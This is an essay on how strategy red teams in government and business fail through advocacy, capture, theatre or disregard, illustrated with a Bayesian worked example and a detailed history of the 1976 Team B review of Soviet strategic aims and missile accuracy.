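# Team B, captured red cells and other failures of strategic red-teaming

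## What a strategy red team is for, and four ways it can fail

A strategy red team is a group assigned to find what is wrong with a plan, an estimate or a policy before events expose it. The colour comes from military maps, which show friendly forces in blue and the enemy in red. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, companies and civilian ministries all use red teams, but they disagree about what the term covers. Micah Zenko, who conducted more than 200 interviews for a book on the subject, named three activities on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* conference call: simulations of a coming event, attempts to break into a defended system, and alternative analysis, in which people outside the daily work question the assumptions behind it. Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, a review of Zenko's book, notes that the usual definition is narrower, covering only analysis from an adversary's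 point of view.

Strategy red teams do alternative analysis, and their results are much harder to score than those of a break-in test. Staff of the US Department of Homeland Security who tried to carry banned weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints succeeded 67 times out of 70, a result that was easy to interpret. Whether an estimate of a rival's missiles is too low, or a pandemic plan assumes the wrong disease, is a matter of judgment until events settle it. Until then, a reader has to judge the red team's results by who the critics were, who picked them and what they were allowed to see.

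In mid-2025, for example, the UK Government announced that the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science would pilot red teaming that autumn, as part of a review of the country's capacity to respond to emergencies, and would have a broader capability ready by autumn 2026. A red team's sponsor is whoever commissions it, sets its task, pays for it or receives its report. In the British case, the sponsor is the Cabinet Office, or any ministry that calls the team in to test its own plans. The terms of reference, the sponsor's written mandate, set the question, scope, access and deadline, and who sees the result.

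A red cell, in American intelligence usage, is a small standing unit inside an organisation that writes unconventional or contrary analysis. The CIA set up its Red Cell just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in Zenko's description the unit picks its own subjects and does not have to clear its papers with other offices. (The British military uses the same phrase for a team that plays the adversary.)

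A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. The name comes from the Roman Catholic Church, whose *advocatus diaboli* had to challenge every candidate for sainthood. According to Skeptic's *Advocatus Diaboli*, Zenko traces red teaming to that office. Authentic dissent comes from someone who sincerely holds the contrary view, and psychologists have run experiments on whether the difference matters to listeners.

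Competitive analysis gives two teams the same evidence and has them reach separate conclusions. It is also called Team A/Team B, after a 1976 exercise that set a panel of outsiders against the CIA's own analysts. A later example is the committee that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998, which reviewed the data US intelligence agencies already had on ballistic missiles and reached different conclusions about the threat. Even specialists use these labels loosely. The Defense Science Board, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), listed that committee under devil's advocates, although its members were reporting their own conclusions.

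### Why organisations want them

People who work together come to share assumptions, and then stop noticing them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* of July 2024 found that the Cabinet Office, the health department and the devolved administrations had reached a wrong consensus on three matters. They believed that the country was well prepared for a pandemic. They prepared in effect only for influenza, assuming that this would do for any pandemic. And they gave too little thought in advance to how well measures such as social distancing would work. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the national public health agency, told the Inquiry that the agency had only ever planned for cases in the low hundreds. Outside opinion did not correct them, since a 2019 international index had ranked the UK second in the world for preparedness. The problem is worse for intelligence analysts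 because their subjects hide things. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's manual of analytic techniques, calls it the "mind-set" challenge.

Some people do notice the bad assumption but keep quiet because of who holds it. On the Council on Foreign Relations call, Zenko repeated a Marine lieutenant colonel's remark that a rising officer earns more praise for reading the boss's mind than for thinking critically. Some people fear retaliation, but Zenko thinks more stay silent because they expect speaking up to be pointless. His corporate example is General Motors, which hired a law firm in 2014 to investigate its faulty ignition switches. By his account, the investigation traced the failure to a company culture in which the board stressed quarterly profits above all and engineers were told to describe faults in language that played down the risk.

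Silence then spreads, because each person who goes along gives the next one more reason to do so. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986. A number of engineers and managers knew of a flaw in the rocket boosters that cold weather would make worse, but they failed to press the issue with their superiors, partly because others were saying nothing. The handbook also cites Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which 75% of participants agreed at least once in 12 trials with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. That figure counts even someone who resisted 11 times out of 12. Ten people in agreement may therefore represent only two or three independent judgments, and it is hard to tell from outside how many there are.

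An outsider can help with all of this. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, outsiders bring a fresh view and can ask awkward questions without fearing for their careers. The Inquiry also gave an example of how a non-expert can help. In Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country. Hunt refused, and officials then wrote new protocols for making such decisions.

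An organisation could teach everyone to think critically instead of setting up a special team. Zenko argues that no large organisation can run on mavericks, because it would have to reinvent every process. Cancian agrees but feels that Zenko under-argues the point. The UK Ministry of Defence has moved some way towards training everyone. The 2021 edition of its red-teaming guidance puts less weight on formal teams, which take time and people, and more on a "red team mindset" that staff apply to their own work. That may well be the right choice for everyday decisions. But a trained insider still has the same boss, so the method seems better suited to exposing unexamined assumptions than to overcoming deference.

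### Advocacy and capture: verdicts that carry little information

The chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Red teams tend to fail in four ways, two of which, advocacy and capture, make the team's verdict itself unreliable.

A red team fails through advocacy when it objects regardless of the evidence, either because the sponsor picked people who would or because its members are inclined to. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an unscrupulous user can have a red team carry out "hatchet jobs".

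A red team is captured when it depends on the people it tests and so tends to clear them. This can happen without anyone applying pressure, because, as the Defense Science Board observed, a team can do it to itself by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants. The British plan has one of the conditions for capture built in. The Inquiry had asked for red teams from outside government and the civil service. Ministers agreed that red teams work but were non-committal about bringing in outsiders, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. A government office will lead the new capability, and ministries will call on it case by case to test their own planning. This doesn't prove capture, and a well-protected civil servant can be blunt, but the people under test will have a say in whether the test happens.

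Advocacy and capture look like opposites, yet they do the same damage. Each makes the verdict predictable, and a predictable verdict tells the sponsor little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little:

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{flawed})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{sound})}$$

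After the team objects, the odds that the plan is flawed equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as likely the team is to object to a flawed plan as to a sound one. All the figures that follow are invented.

A discriminating team informs the sponsor whether it objects to a plan or clears it. Suppose the sponsor initially sees a 30% chance that the plan has a serious flaw, or odds of 3 to 7, and the team objects to 80% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. An objection multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, giving 12 to 7, or about 63%. If the team clears the plan, the multiplier is 0.2/0.8, and the chance of a flaw drops to about 10%.

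Now take an advocate that objects to 95% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones. Its objection multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the 30% becomes about 31%. A captured team, which objects to 5% of flawed plans and 2% of sound ones, clears nearly everything. When it clears this plan, the chance of a flaw slips from 30% to about 29%. The same sums are easier to see across 1,000 plans, of which 300 are flawed:

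| Team (invented figures) | Objections to the 300 flawed plans | Objections to the 700 sound plans | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 240 | 140 | 63% | 10% |
| Advocate | 285 | 630 | 31% | 18% |
| Captured | 15 | 14 | 52% | 29% |

Most of the harm comes when a sponsor mistakes the captured team for a discriminating one. After a verdict of "clear", the sponsor will put the risk at 10%, when 29% is right.

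The table also shows that when the captured team does object, which is rare, the chance of a flaw rises to 52%. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues more generally that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader a warning that a neutral adviser cannot. The argument builds on a model of political advice from Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*. That claim is too strong for the figures above, because an objection from the discriminating team is still stronger evidence of a flaw (63% against 52%). It would hold if the captured team hardly ever objected to a sound plan. If its rate of such objections fell from 2% to 0.5%, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw to 81%. However, the sponsor would have to know how biased the team is, and would wait a long time for the signal, since even the captured team in the table objects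 only 29 times in 1,000.

The calculation measures only what someone can learn from the verdict alone, a limit that matters for several of the cases that follow. A biased team may still produce an argument worth checking. An advocate who attacks nine out of ten sound plans may still spot an arithmetical error or a supply line with no backup, and the sponsor can confirm the error regardless of who found it or why. When the evidence is secret or belongs to a company, outside readers cannot check the argument and have to rely on the team's reputation. Even if every point in an advocate's paper is correct, the paper may still leave out whatever favoured the plan.

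### Theatre and disregard: failures of the decision

A red team can be highly discriminating and still make no difference. Suppose the discriminating team's sponsor would postpone the plan if the chance of a flaw rose above 50% (another invented figure). An objection would raise the chance to 63%, so the sponsor would postpone the plan, while a clearance would lower it to 10% and the plan would proceed.

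A red team is theatre when an organisation holds the exercise for show and no result could change the decision. Cancian, summarising Zenko, describes red teams that serve as cover for a choice leaders have already made. A sponsor can get much the same effect by limiting what the team may find. On the Council on Foreign Relations call, Zenko described companies that hire people to attack their networks but confine them to two entry points between midnight and five in the morning. A real intruder would not keep to those hours. For a strategy red team, the equivalent is a mandate that leaves out the doubtful assumption. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that some of the expert groups that challenged official risk assessments had a narrow remit and that their members had little say in what they examined. A narrow remit can also come from a tight deadline or habit, so it is weak evidence of theatre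 by itself.

Disregard occurs when a sound warning could have changed a decision but did not. Before September 11, 2001, a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration warned of critical gaps in security, but by Cancian's account the warning did not lead to action. Exercise Cygnus is a better documented case, though it was a rehearsal and not a red team. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that eight of the exercise's recommendations were only partly complete and about six were not completed at all. The effect of this is hard to judge, because Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic and so shared the assumption that the Inquiry later faulted. Even if the government had carried out every recommendation, it would still have been preparing for the wrong disease.

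A leader can overrule a red team without disregarding it. The Defense Science Board wanted leaders to consider a team's findings seriously, which it said does not mean accepting them. Even the discriminating team in the table raises 140 false alarms among its 380 objections, so a sponsor who always gave way would abandon many sound plans. Anyone who accuses a sponsor of disregard therefore has to show that the warning was sound given what people knew at the time, which is difficult once the outcome is known. Guarding against capture can also make disregard more likely. The board thought the hardest part of running a red team was the trade-off between independence and interaction, since a team that keeps its distance from the people it tests may end up as just another outside critic.

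Theatre and disregard look the same from outside, since in both cases there is a critical report and an unchanged plan. Telling them apart requires evidence of whether the decision was still open when the report arrived, usually dated documents or testimony from the decision-makers.

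## Team B, 1976: who commissioned it, who sat on it and what it wrote

In 1976 three panels of experts re-examined the secret evidence behind the US intelligence agencies' annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Officials called the panels Team B and the agencies' own analysts Team A. Two panels worked on technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined what the Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for. In later arguments, "Team B" usually means this panel alone.

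### The advisory board's complaint

The estimate, part of the series numbered 11-3/8, was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' formal joint judgment. The Director of Central Intelligence issued it, and officials used it to plan the defence budget and prepare for arms talks.

By the mid-1970s the series had a poor record, which Pipes's panel reviewed in its report, now among the CIA's declassified papers as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). In 1964 the estimators saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles. By 1967-68 they conceded that it might be aiming at parity, but they did not treat Soviet superiority as a serious possibility until 1974-75. Over the same period the two countries were negotiating limits on these weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), as part of the easing of relations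 called détente. Disagreements about Soviet missiles therefore also bore on whether the 1972 agreements had been wise.

Major General George Keegan, the Air Force's chief of intelligence, had concluded from Soviet shelters, ships and missiles that Moscow was preparing for offensive war. David Binder described Keegan's role in a *New York Times* story of December 26, 1976, a copy of which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Presidential Handwriting, 1/3/1977 (2)* (1977). In 1974 Keegan's dissents from the intelligence estimate caused such controversy that the White House had him argue his case before the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the president. Its members included the physicists Edward Teller and John Foster, Edwin Land of Polaroid and Robert Galvin of Motorola.

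On August 8, 1975, the board's chairman, retired admiral George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter asking for a change. His *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)* (Anderson, 1975) called the 1974 estimate "seriously misleading". The estimate's analysts had judged it extremely unlikely that, in the next ten years, Soviet leaders would think they could launch an attack that prevented devastating American retaliation. Anderson replied that the evidence was conflicting, often flimsy and in places missing. He said the analysts had averaged the best and worst cases for missile accuracy when the data could support either, assumed that American missile submarines would remain invulnerable through 1985, and paid too little attention to threats against bombers.

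In his letter, Anderson mainly proposed "separate and competitive" analyses of the most critical questions. He also suggested a milder option, in which the agencies themselves would write their best case that the country faced a serious problem and their best case that it did not. That would have produced two openly one-sided documents. The 1976 exercise instead paired a one-sided document with an ordinary committee estimate.

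The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records that Foster presented the case to Ford that afternoon and met objections at once. Foster conceded that the estimate might be right but thought it overstated a single point of view. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, sympathised because he had found that the agencies tended to "waffle over disputes". But he feared that if officials always asked for two views, they would become stylised, and he thought about 85% of issues did not need a second view. When Ford doubted that the agencies could produce a competing judgment in-house, Kissinger answered that nobody outside had the knowledge. Land said that some outsiders had had access for years. Ford told the board to draft a directive.

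### Colby deflects and Bush agrees

William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, had earlier proposed a devil's advocate for estimates, but did not want this. With the agency chiefs' unanimous support, he suggested that the board read the 1975 estimate, which was nearly finished, before deciding what to do. In a December 2 letter to Anderson, which the CIA filed with its *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), he called the board's statements "sweeping" and worried that the president might get a very wrong impression of the estimates.

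The delay lasted a few months. The board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate too, and in April 1976 a committee of Galvin, Teller and Foster again asked for a competitive analysis. By then George Bush had replaced Colby. The CIA's own work had also strengthened the critics' case somewhat. According to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, the press reported in May that the agency had doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, though not its estimate of the weapons the money had bought.

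On May 26 a senior CIA official, George Carver, asked Bush's permission to send the board a draft of the terms. The CIA, the organisation under test, had written the draft as a letter for the board to sign. Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK" on Carver's note. The board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, then sent the terms to Bush as a joint proposal.

They were careful rules. Cherne, in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, listed twelve, which together set out this procedure:

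- Bush, in consultation with the national security adviser, would choose three issues. Bush would then select a B team for each, in consultation with the board's committee.
- Members had to be experts who could get security clearances and who were not working on the estimate. They would see all the information that Team A saw and finish their drafts on the same schedule.
- The teams would exchange drafts, meet to defend them, revise them if they wished and comment on each other's work in writing. Cherne wrote twice that nobody was to seek a compromise.
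- Bush would issue the official estimate as usual, with the B teams' papers in a separate volume for selected readers.
- A panel of senior officials who used such estimates would then review the whole experiment.

The rules do not require members to hold any particular opinion. Cherne said the aim was to generate "possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments" from fragmentary evidence, which could in principle have produced a milder reading as well as a harsher one. But according to Binder, the outsiders had to be acceptable to both Bush and the board and hold more pessimistic views than those who believed Moscow wanted rough parity. Pipes's panel confirmed in the introduction to its report that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view than the agencies' consensus.

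The board was the sponsor in nearly every sense. It had complained about the estimate, proposed the test and helped choose the people who would carry it out, and it would receive their findings. The review by senior officials was the only check that neither side controlled, although the board was to have a say in who sat on it. A CIA status note, written after the B teams had commented on the official draft, still listed that review as yet to be done.

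### Three B teams

The panel on missile accuracy mattered because America's Minuteman missiles sat in hardened underground silos, which a warhead can destroy only by landing close to them. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so accuracy matters far more than explosive yield. By Binder's account, the outsiders thought that Soviet missiles might land within a fifteenth of a nautical mile of their targets, while the insiders put the figure closer to a quarter. The insiders' figure is 3.75 times as large, and 3.75 cubed is about 53. If the outsiders were right, each Soviet warhead was as dangerous to a silo as one some fifty times as powerful would be with the accuracy the insiders estimated.

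The teams ended in a stand-off over the accuracy of the new Soviet missiles, though later evidence might settle it. Roland Herbst explained the problem to the other panels on September 9, according to the minutes the CIA released with its record of the *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). His group believed that the Soviets had designed the missiles to be highly accurate, but their actual accuracy depended on the quality of the guidance system, and there were no data on that for the two most important missiles.

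A second technical panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying bombers. Charles Lerch, who spoke for it at the same meeting, and his colleague Jim Drake complained that there was more data than they could evaluate in the time, and that even the agencies had not thoroughly analysed all of it. Here the two sides changed each other's views, and participants told Binder that both came to agree that the Soviets could not yet stop low-flying American bombers, although they were investing heavily in trying. The question was directly relevant to whether to build a new bomber, the B-1.

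Soviet anti-submarine warfare had been one of the board's three main complaints in 1975, and the organisers considered it as another technical topic. They dropped it when the Navy objected vehemently on security grounds, so no panel of specialists examined it. Pipes's panel still covered it in one of its ten papers on Soviet weapons.

### The objectives panel

Pipes had four associates. William Van Cleave, a professor at the University of Southern California and a former SALT delegate, thought Soviet concealment made the agreements hard to verify. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, believed the Soviets were building forces to fight a war, with deterrence as a side benefit. John Vogt, a retired Air Force general, was sure the Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range was in dispute, was a strategic weapon. Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation saw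 the Soviets as concerned with winning a war and the Americans as concerned with preventing one.

The team also had five advisers. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, had resigned from the SALT delegation in 1974 and become a public critic of détente. Foy Kohler had been ambassador to Moscow. Ambassador Seymour Weiss stressed how the Soviets could use their forces to put political pressure on the United States. Paul Wolfowitz, of the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought Soviet leaders were more sceptical about US-Soviet relations than Washington was. The fifth was Major General Jasper Welch of the Air Force.

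The panel's members argued with one another, but none of them was there to defend the official view. Vogt disputed Graham's remark about deterrence. He said the Soviets would rather avoid war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. When Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets might be hiding a missile capability, Welch replied that in this case they had little to gain by hiding it.

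According to the CIA's minutes of the first meeting, on August 18, Pipes remarked that the board had given the team no fixed definition of its mandate and that perhaps this was just as well. The members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, for example that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their library of working documents would not be complete until the following Monday. They had thus reached one of the report's main conclusions before they began reading together, though several of them had worked with such estimates for years.

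A week later Pipes asked the panel to see whether the evidence allowed a different estimate of the threat and, if so, to make the strongest possible case for it. He also asked it to criticise the methods behind the official estimates. In its report, the panel later described its mandate as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimators thought. That wording favoured a particular conclusion, which Cherne's letter had not done.

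Most members could spend only a day or two a week on the work. The panel had twelve weeks, and wrote in the report's introduction that this was clearly insufficient and had caused flaws in the report.

### What the panel argued

The panel's report begins with how the agencies collected intelligence. Because the Soviet Union was a closed society, most of the hard evidence came from satellites and listening devices, which revealed what weapons the Soviets had but little about why they wanted them. Analysts had therefore concentrated on hardware and written little or nothing about Soviet purposes.

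Pipes and his colleagues argued that nobody can interpret weapons without some idea of their purpose. An analyst who does not work out an adversary's aims openly will assume them without noticing, most easily by supposing that the adversary thinks as Americans do. The panel called this "mirror-imaging" and thought it perhaps the gravest cause of the misunderstanding of Soviet aims. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and supposed that Soviet leaders did too. Because they saw military spending as a burden on the civilian economy, they also supposed that Moscow was eager to cut it. The panel also found an assumption in the estimates that the Soviets armed mainly in reaction to the United States and would relax once they had reached parity.

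The panel countered that Russia had probably invaded others more often than it had been invaded, and that it sought security at its neighbours' expense. According to the panel, Soviet military writers followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war, including nuclear war, as an instrument of policy. They thought in terms of the "correlation of forces", a balance that included economic strength, political power and morale as well as arms. Soviet doctrine called for caution when the balance was unfavourable and action when it was favourable. The panel held that analysts should treat what Soviet leaders told their own officials as close to an order, because rulers in such a system could not say one thing to them and mean another without confusing the people who carried out their policy.

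From these premises, Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and sought as much strategic superiority as they could get. If they could not build a war-winning force, they would settle for enough of an advantage to be less afraid than Washington of using nuclear weapons first. Team B held that the ultimate Soviet goal was global hegemony, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

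The ten papers on weapons supply the physical evidence, and in them the panel inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet capabilities. The Soviets were building shelters for civilians and hardening their command posts, which the panel took as proof that they intended to fight a nuclear war and not merely deter one. They were also going to produce the SS-20, a mobile missile whose range they could quickly make intercontinental by adding a third stage. The panel argued that estimators had judged each programme separately and so had missed their combined significance.

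But a country that only wanted to deter an attack would have done many of the same things. A deterrent works only if it survives a first strike, which is a good reason to harden command posts and put missiles on vehicles. This problem came up in the panel on September 8, when someone (the CIA has blacked out the name) asked whether convertible missiles were meant to survive an attack or to increase the number of weapons that could reach a target. One participant thought Soviet motives were hard to determine. Graham answered that the evidence pointed to the second purpose.

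Doctrine was supposed to break the tie, so the argument depended heavily on the panel's reading of it. The panel also had an explanation for most of the contrary evidence. It held that Soviet leaders had been cautious in past crises because they were weaker, that Khrushchev had seemed to accept mutual deterrence because the United States was then far ahead, and that Soviet spokesmen who told Western audiences nuclear war would destroy both sides were trying to influence Western opinion. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but together they meant that almost nothing Moscow could have said or done, short of disarming, would have counted against the panel's view.

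The intelligence agencies' own staff also distinguished Team B's criticism from its conclusion. Their draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977), described the alternative view as "asserted, not documented". They had hoped for a well-referenced case built from the same data and did not think they had got one. They also denied that estimators had shaded their judgments to suit détente. But after going through the estimates since 1960, they largely upheld the charge of mirror-imaging, and agreed that analysts had neglected Soviet writings and rarely looked at the weapons programmes as a whole. These concessions carry more weight than the criticisms because they came from the side under attack.

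The report still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted excerpts from it in *From the Archives* (2025), with an introduction arguing that some of the same pitfalls continue to distort American assessments of adversaries.

### The confrontation and the leaks

The two sides worked mostly apart until they had drafts, then met formally three times. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face Pipes's panel of professors, generals and former senior officials. "Sometimes we left them speechless," one of the outsiders told Binder. An intelligence officer called it "an absolute disaster for the C.I.A.", and one of the agency's estimators complained that the arrangement was rather unfair because the outsiders felt they had a broader mandate and used it. By these accounts the outsiders won the debate, but that is poor evidence that they were right, because they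 were practised advocates arguing against specialists.

On December 2, the day after the date on its report, the panel discussed how to reach a wider audience. According to the minutes, the CIA had already refused to declassify the text. Pipes suggested writing articles without the secret material and filing a Freedom of Information Act request, which Graham thought unrealistic. Nitze proposed new papers at a lower classification. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team.

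Bush and Cherne had both ordered that nothing get out, but there were leaks anyway, most prominently in Binder's front-page story the day after Christmas, less than four weeks before Jimmy Carter took office. Senate investigators could not establish who was responsible. The minutes show that the panel wanted publicity, but not that any member leaked.

The findings then became part of the campaign against arms control. Pipes and Nitze were both active in the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that announced its formation in November 1976 and became a leading opponent of the 1979 SALT II treaty. In July 1977 Pipes did what he had suggested to the panel and published an article in *Commentary* magazine, arguing that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The Senate never ratified the treaty, but it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to that,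 because Carter asked senators to postpone the vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### Whether the panel turned the estimate around

A common version of the story, in which the outsiders overturned the official estimate, comes from Binder's article, where General Keegan "was said to believe" that the insiders had shifted 180 degrees. Keegan was not a neutral witness, because he had dissented from the agencies' view of Soviet intentions for 22 years, briefed Pipes's panel and filed many dissents to the 1976 estimate.

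The shift toward pessimism had begun before Team B existed. The notes for the CIA's briefing of the board on December 4, 1975, describe that year's estimate as more pessimistic in outlook than the one before, although its judgments had not changed markedly. Pipes's panel quoted a passage from the 1975 estimate on the "elusive question" of whether Soviet leaders were seeking some form of nuclear superiority.

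The agencies did not adopt the panel's conclusion afterwards. The 1976 estimate, dated December 21 in the CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*, had exposed so much disagreement about Soviet aims that the agencies wrote a companion estimate on that subject alone. Bush explained in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush) to Recipients* that the companion estimate was meant to help readers understand the argument "rather than to resolve it". The agencies agreed that the Soviets sought military advantage and had never accepted mutual assured destruction (the idea that a force able to devastate the other side in reply is enough). They disagreed about the panel's central claim, that Soviet leaders saw a war-winning capability as a realistic goal.

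Team B probably had some effect. Bush told Binder that the competitive analysis had contributed new interpretations of older evidence, alongside new evidence from the past year, and some government analysts changed their assessments. In their February 1977 review, the agencies' staff attributed the change to slow, continuous reappraisal, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. Most likely, the outsiders strengthened an existing faction inside the agencies and helped push an estimate further in the direction it was already going.

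### The Senate's verdict

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence conducted the fullest contemporary inquiry, reported in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Its investigators read the documents, reviewed the estimates since 1959 and interviewed people from both teams and the board.

The committee found that review by outside experts was legitimate and that past estimates would have benefited from it. It judged the two technical panels the most rewarding part of the exercise, with real give-and-take, and wrote that they "clearly made a constructive contribution". It found that Pipes's panel had also made some useful technical criticisms, but that there had been little give-and-take on the broader issues. The committee wrote that the panel represented only one segment of opinion and that its composition was "so structured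 that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking much earlier estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The committee called the claim of a 180-degree turn incorrect.

The committee also faulted the agencies for sending junior analysts into the debate and for monitoring the panel loosely, and it found their discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful. It wanted outside critiques to continue, but from groups that were "broadly representative in character" and under stricter supervision.

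Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, went much further in separate views. He wrote that competitive analysis had been "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He argued that the board called the estimates deficient because it disagreed with them. The estimates already had room for dissent, and the Defense Department had more people on Team A in 1976 than either the CIA or the State Department. Hart thought the exercise had intimidated people with more balanced opinions.

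The record supports part of this. Pessimists were indisputably selected for Team B, and every fault Anderson found in 1975 made the threat look too small. But Anderson had also asked the agencies to write their best case that there was no serious problem, and Foster had told Ford that the estimate might be right. People who only wanted a bleaker answer would have had little reason to do either. The committee as a whole criticised the structure of the exercise and did not endorse Hart's account of the motive.

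Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, rejected the complaint about membership, arguing that a team meant to challenge an estimate should consist of people who disagree with it. He wrote that for a similar experiment in 1962, it would have made sense to pick analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles of a few years before. He also argued that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased, and that the agencies' habit of seeking consensus needed disrupting.

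Moynihan has a good case for including dissenters, and the agencies' own staff found enough truth in the charge of mirror-imaging to support it. But his argument depends on the main purpose being to discover why earlier estimates had been so misleading, and Cherne's letter had left open whether the current one was wrong. A panel of critics is a sensible choice for explaining a known error, but its objection is little evidence by itself that an error exists. Most people could not check the panel's arguments in 1976, because the report was Top Secret and the public had only the leaks.

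The committee declined to judge which side had been right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, objected that nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

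## Whether Team B was right, and whether that matters in judging it

Nobody in Washington could have settled Senator Wallop's question in 1978, because the best evidence was in Soviet files. Some of that evidence is now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official documents and his own notes on missile programmes. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared them with the American estimates. Kataev's papers mainly concern missiles, so they are a much weaker test of Team B's claims about bombers, shelters and submarines.

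### Missile accuracy and the "window of vulnerability"

Engineers state a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target inside which half the warheads land. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at its own target. American intelligence agencies put these missiles' CEP at about 470 metres. If Binder's newspaper account is right, the technical panel on accuracy thought it might be about 120 metres (a fifteenth of a nautical mile). The figures in Kataev's papers imply a CEP of 650 to 700 metres.

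The agencies and the panel had therefore both overestimated the missiles' accuracy, the panel by far more. The only Soviet warhead in Podvig's tables that matches the panel's figure is a guided one that never entered service. The agencies at first resisted the panel, but in their estimates after 1976 they generally assumed an accuracy of about 400 metres, which was further from the truth than their original figure.

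American analysts then made a similar mistake about the next generation of missiles, which the Soviet Union began to flight-test in October 1977. They estimated an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet records indicate 350 to 430. In 1985 the agencies revised their figure for one of the missiles from about 220 metres to about 390, which agrees with the Soviet records.

A standard formula shows how much these differences matter. If a warhead crushes a silo whenever it lands within a distance $R$, and a fraction $r$ of missiles work properly, one warhead destroys its target with probability

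$$p = r\left(1-2^{-(R/\text{CEP})^2}\right)$$

and two independent warheads do so with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. The table below uses 85% for reliability, as Podvig does, and an illustrative round figure of 300 metres for $R$.

| Missiles and source of the figure | CEP in metres | Chance that two warheads destroy a silo |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, accuracy panel (as Binder reported it) | 120 | 97% |
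| First generation, agencies before Team B | 470 | 37% |
| First generation, agencies after Team B | 400 | 47% |
| First generation, Soviet records | 650–700 | 19–22% |
| Improved missiles, agencies | 220–280 | 72–85% |
| Improved missiles, Soviet records | 350–430 | 43–56% |

Errors of this size produced the "window of vulnerability", a period starting in the early 1980s when a Soviet first strike could supposedly destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles. The 1981 National Intelligence Estimate said an attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80% of the missiles, and would destroy about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig recalculated the threat from the Soviet figures and found that the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the level the estimate gave for 1981.

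The agencies share the blame for this. They had already warned in their 1975 estimate that Soviet missiles could pose a "major threat" to the Minuteman force in the early 1980s. Pipes's panel on Soviet objectives thought even that estimate was far too optimistic.

The accuracy panel is the more instructive failure because the Senate committee thought the technical panels had worked well. The panel knew it had no data on how well the two most important missiles were guided, and no procedure could supply it. The agencies still changed their estimate, and the change took it further from the truth.

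### Bombers and shelters

In late 1976 the Soviet Union had twenty-odd Backfire bombers at two bases. The objectives panel forecast "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984" and thought a factory expansion might allow more. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of Team B, later put the number in 1984 at 235.

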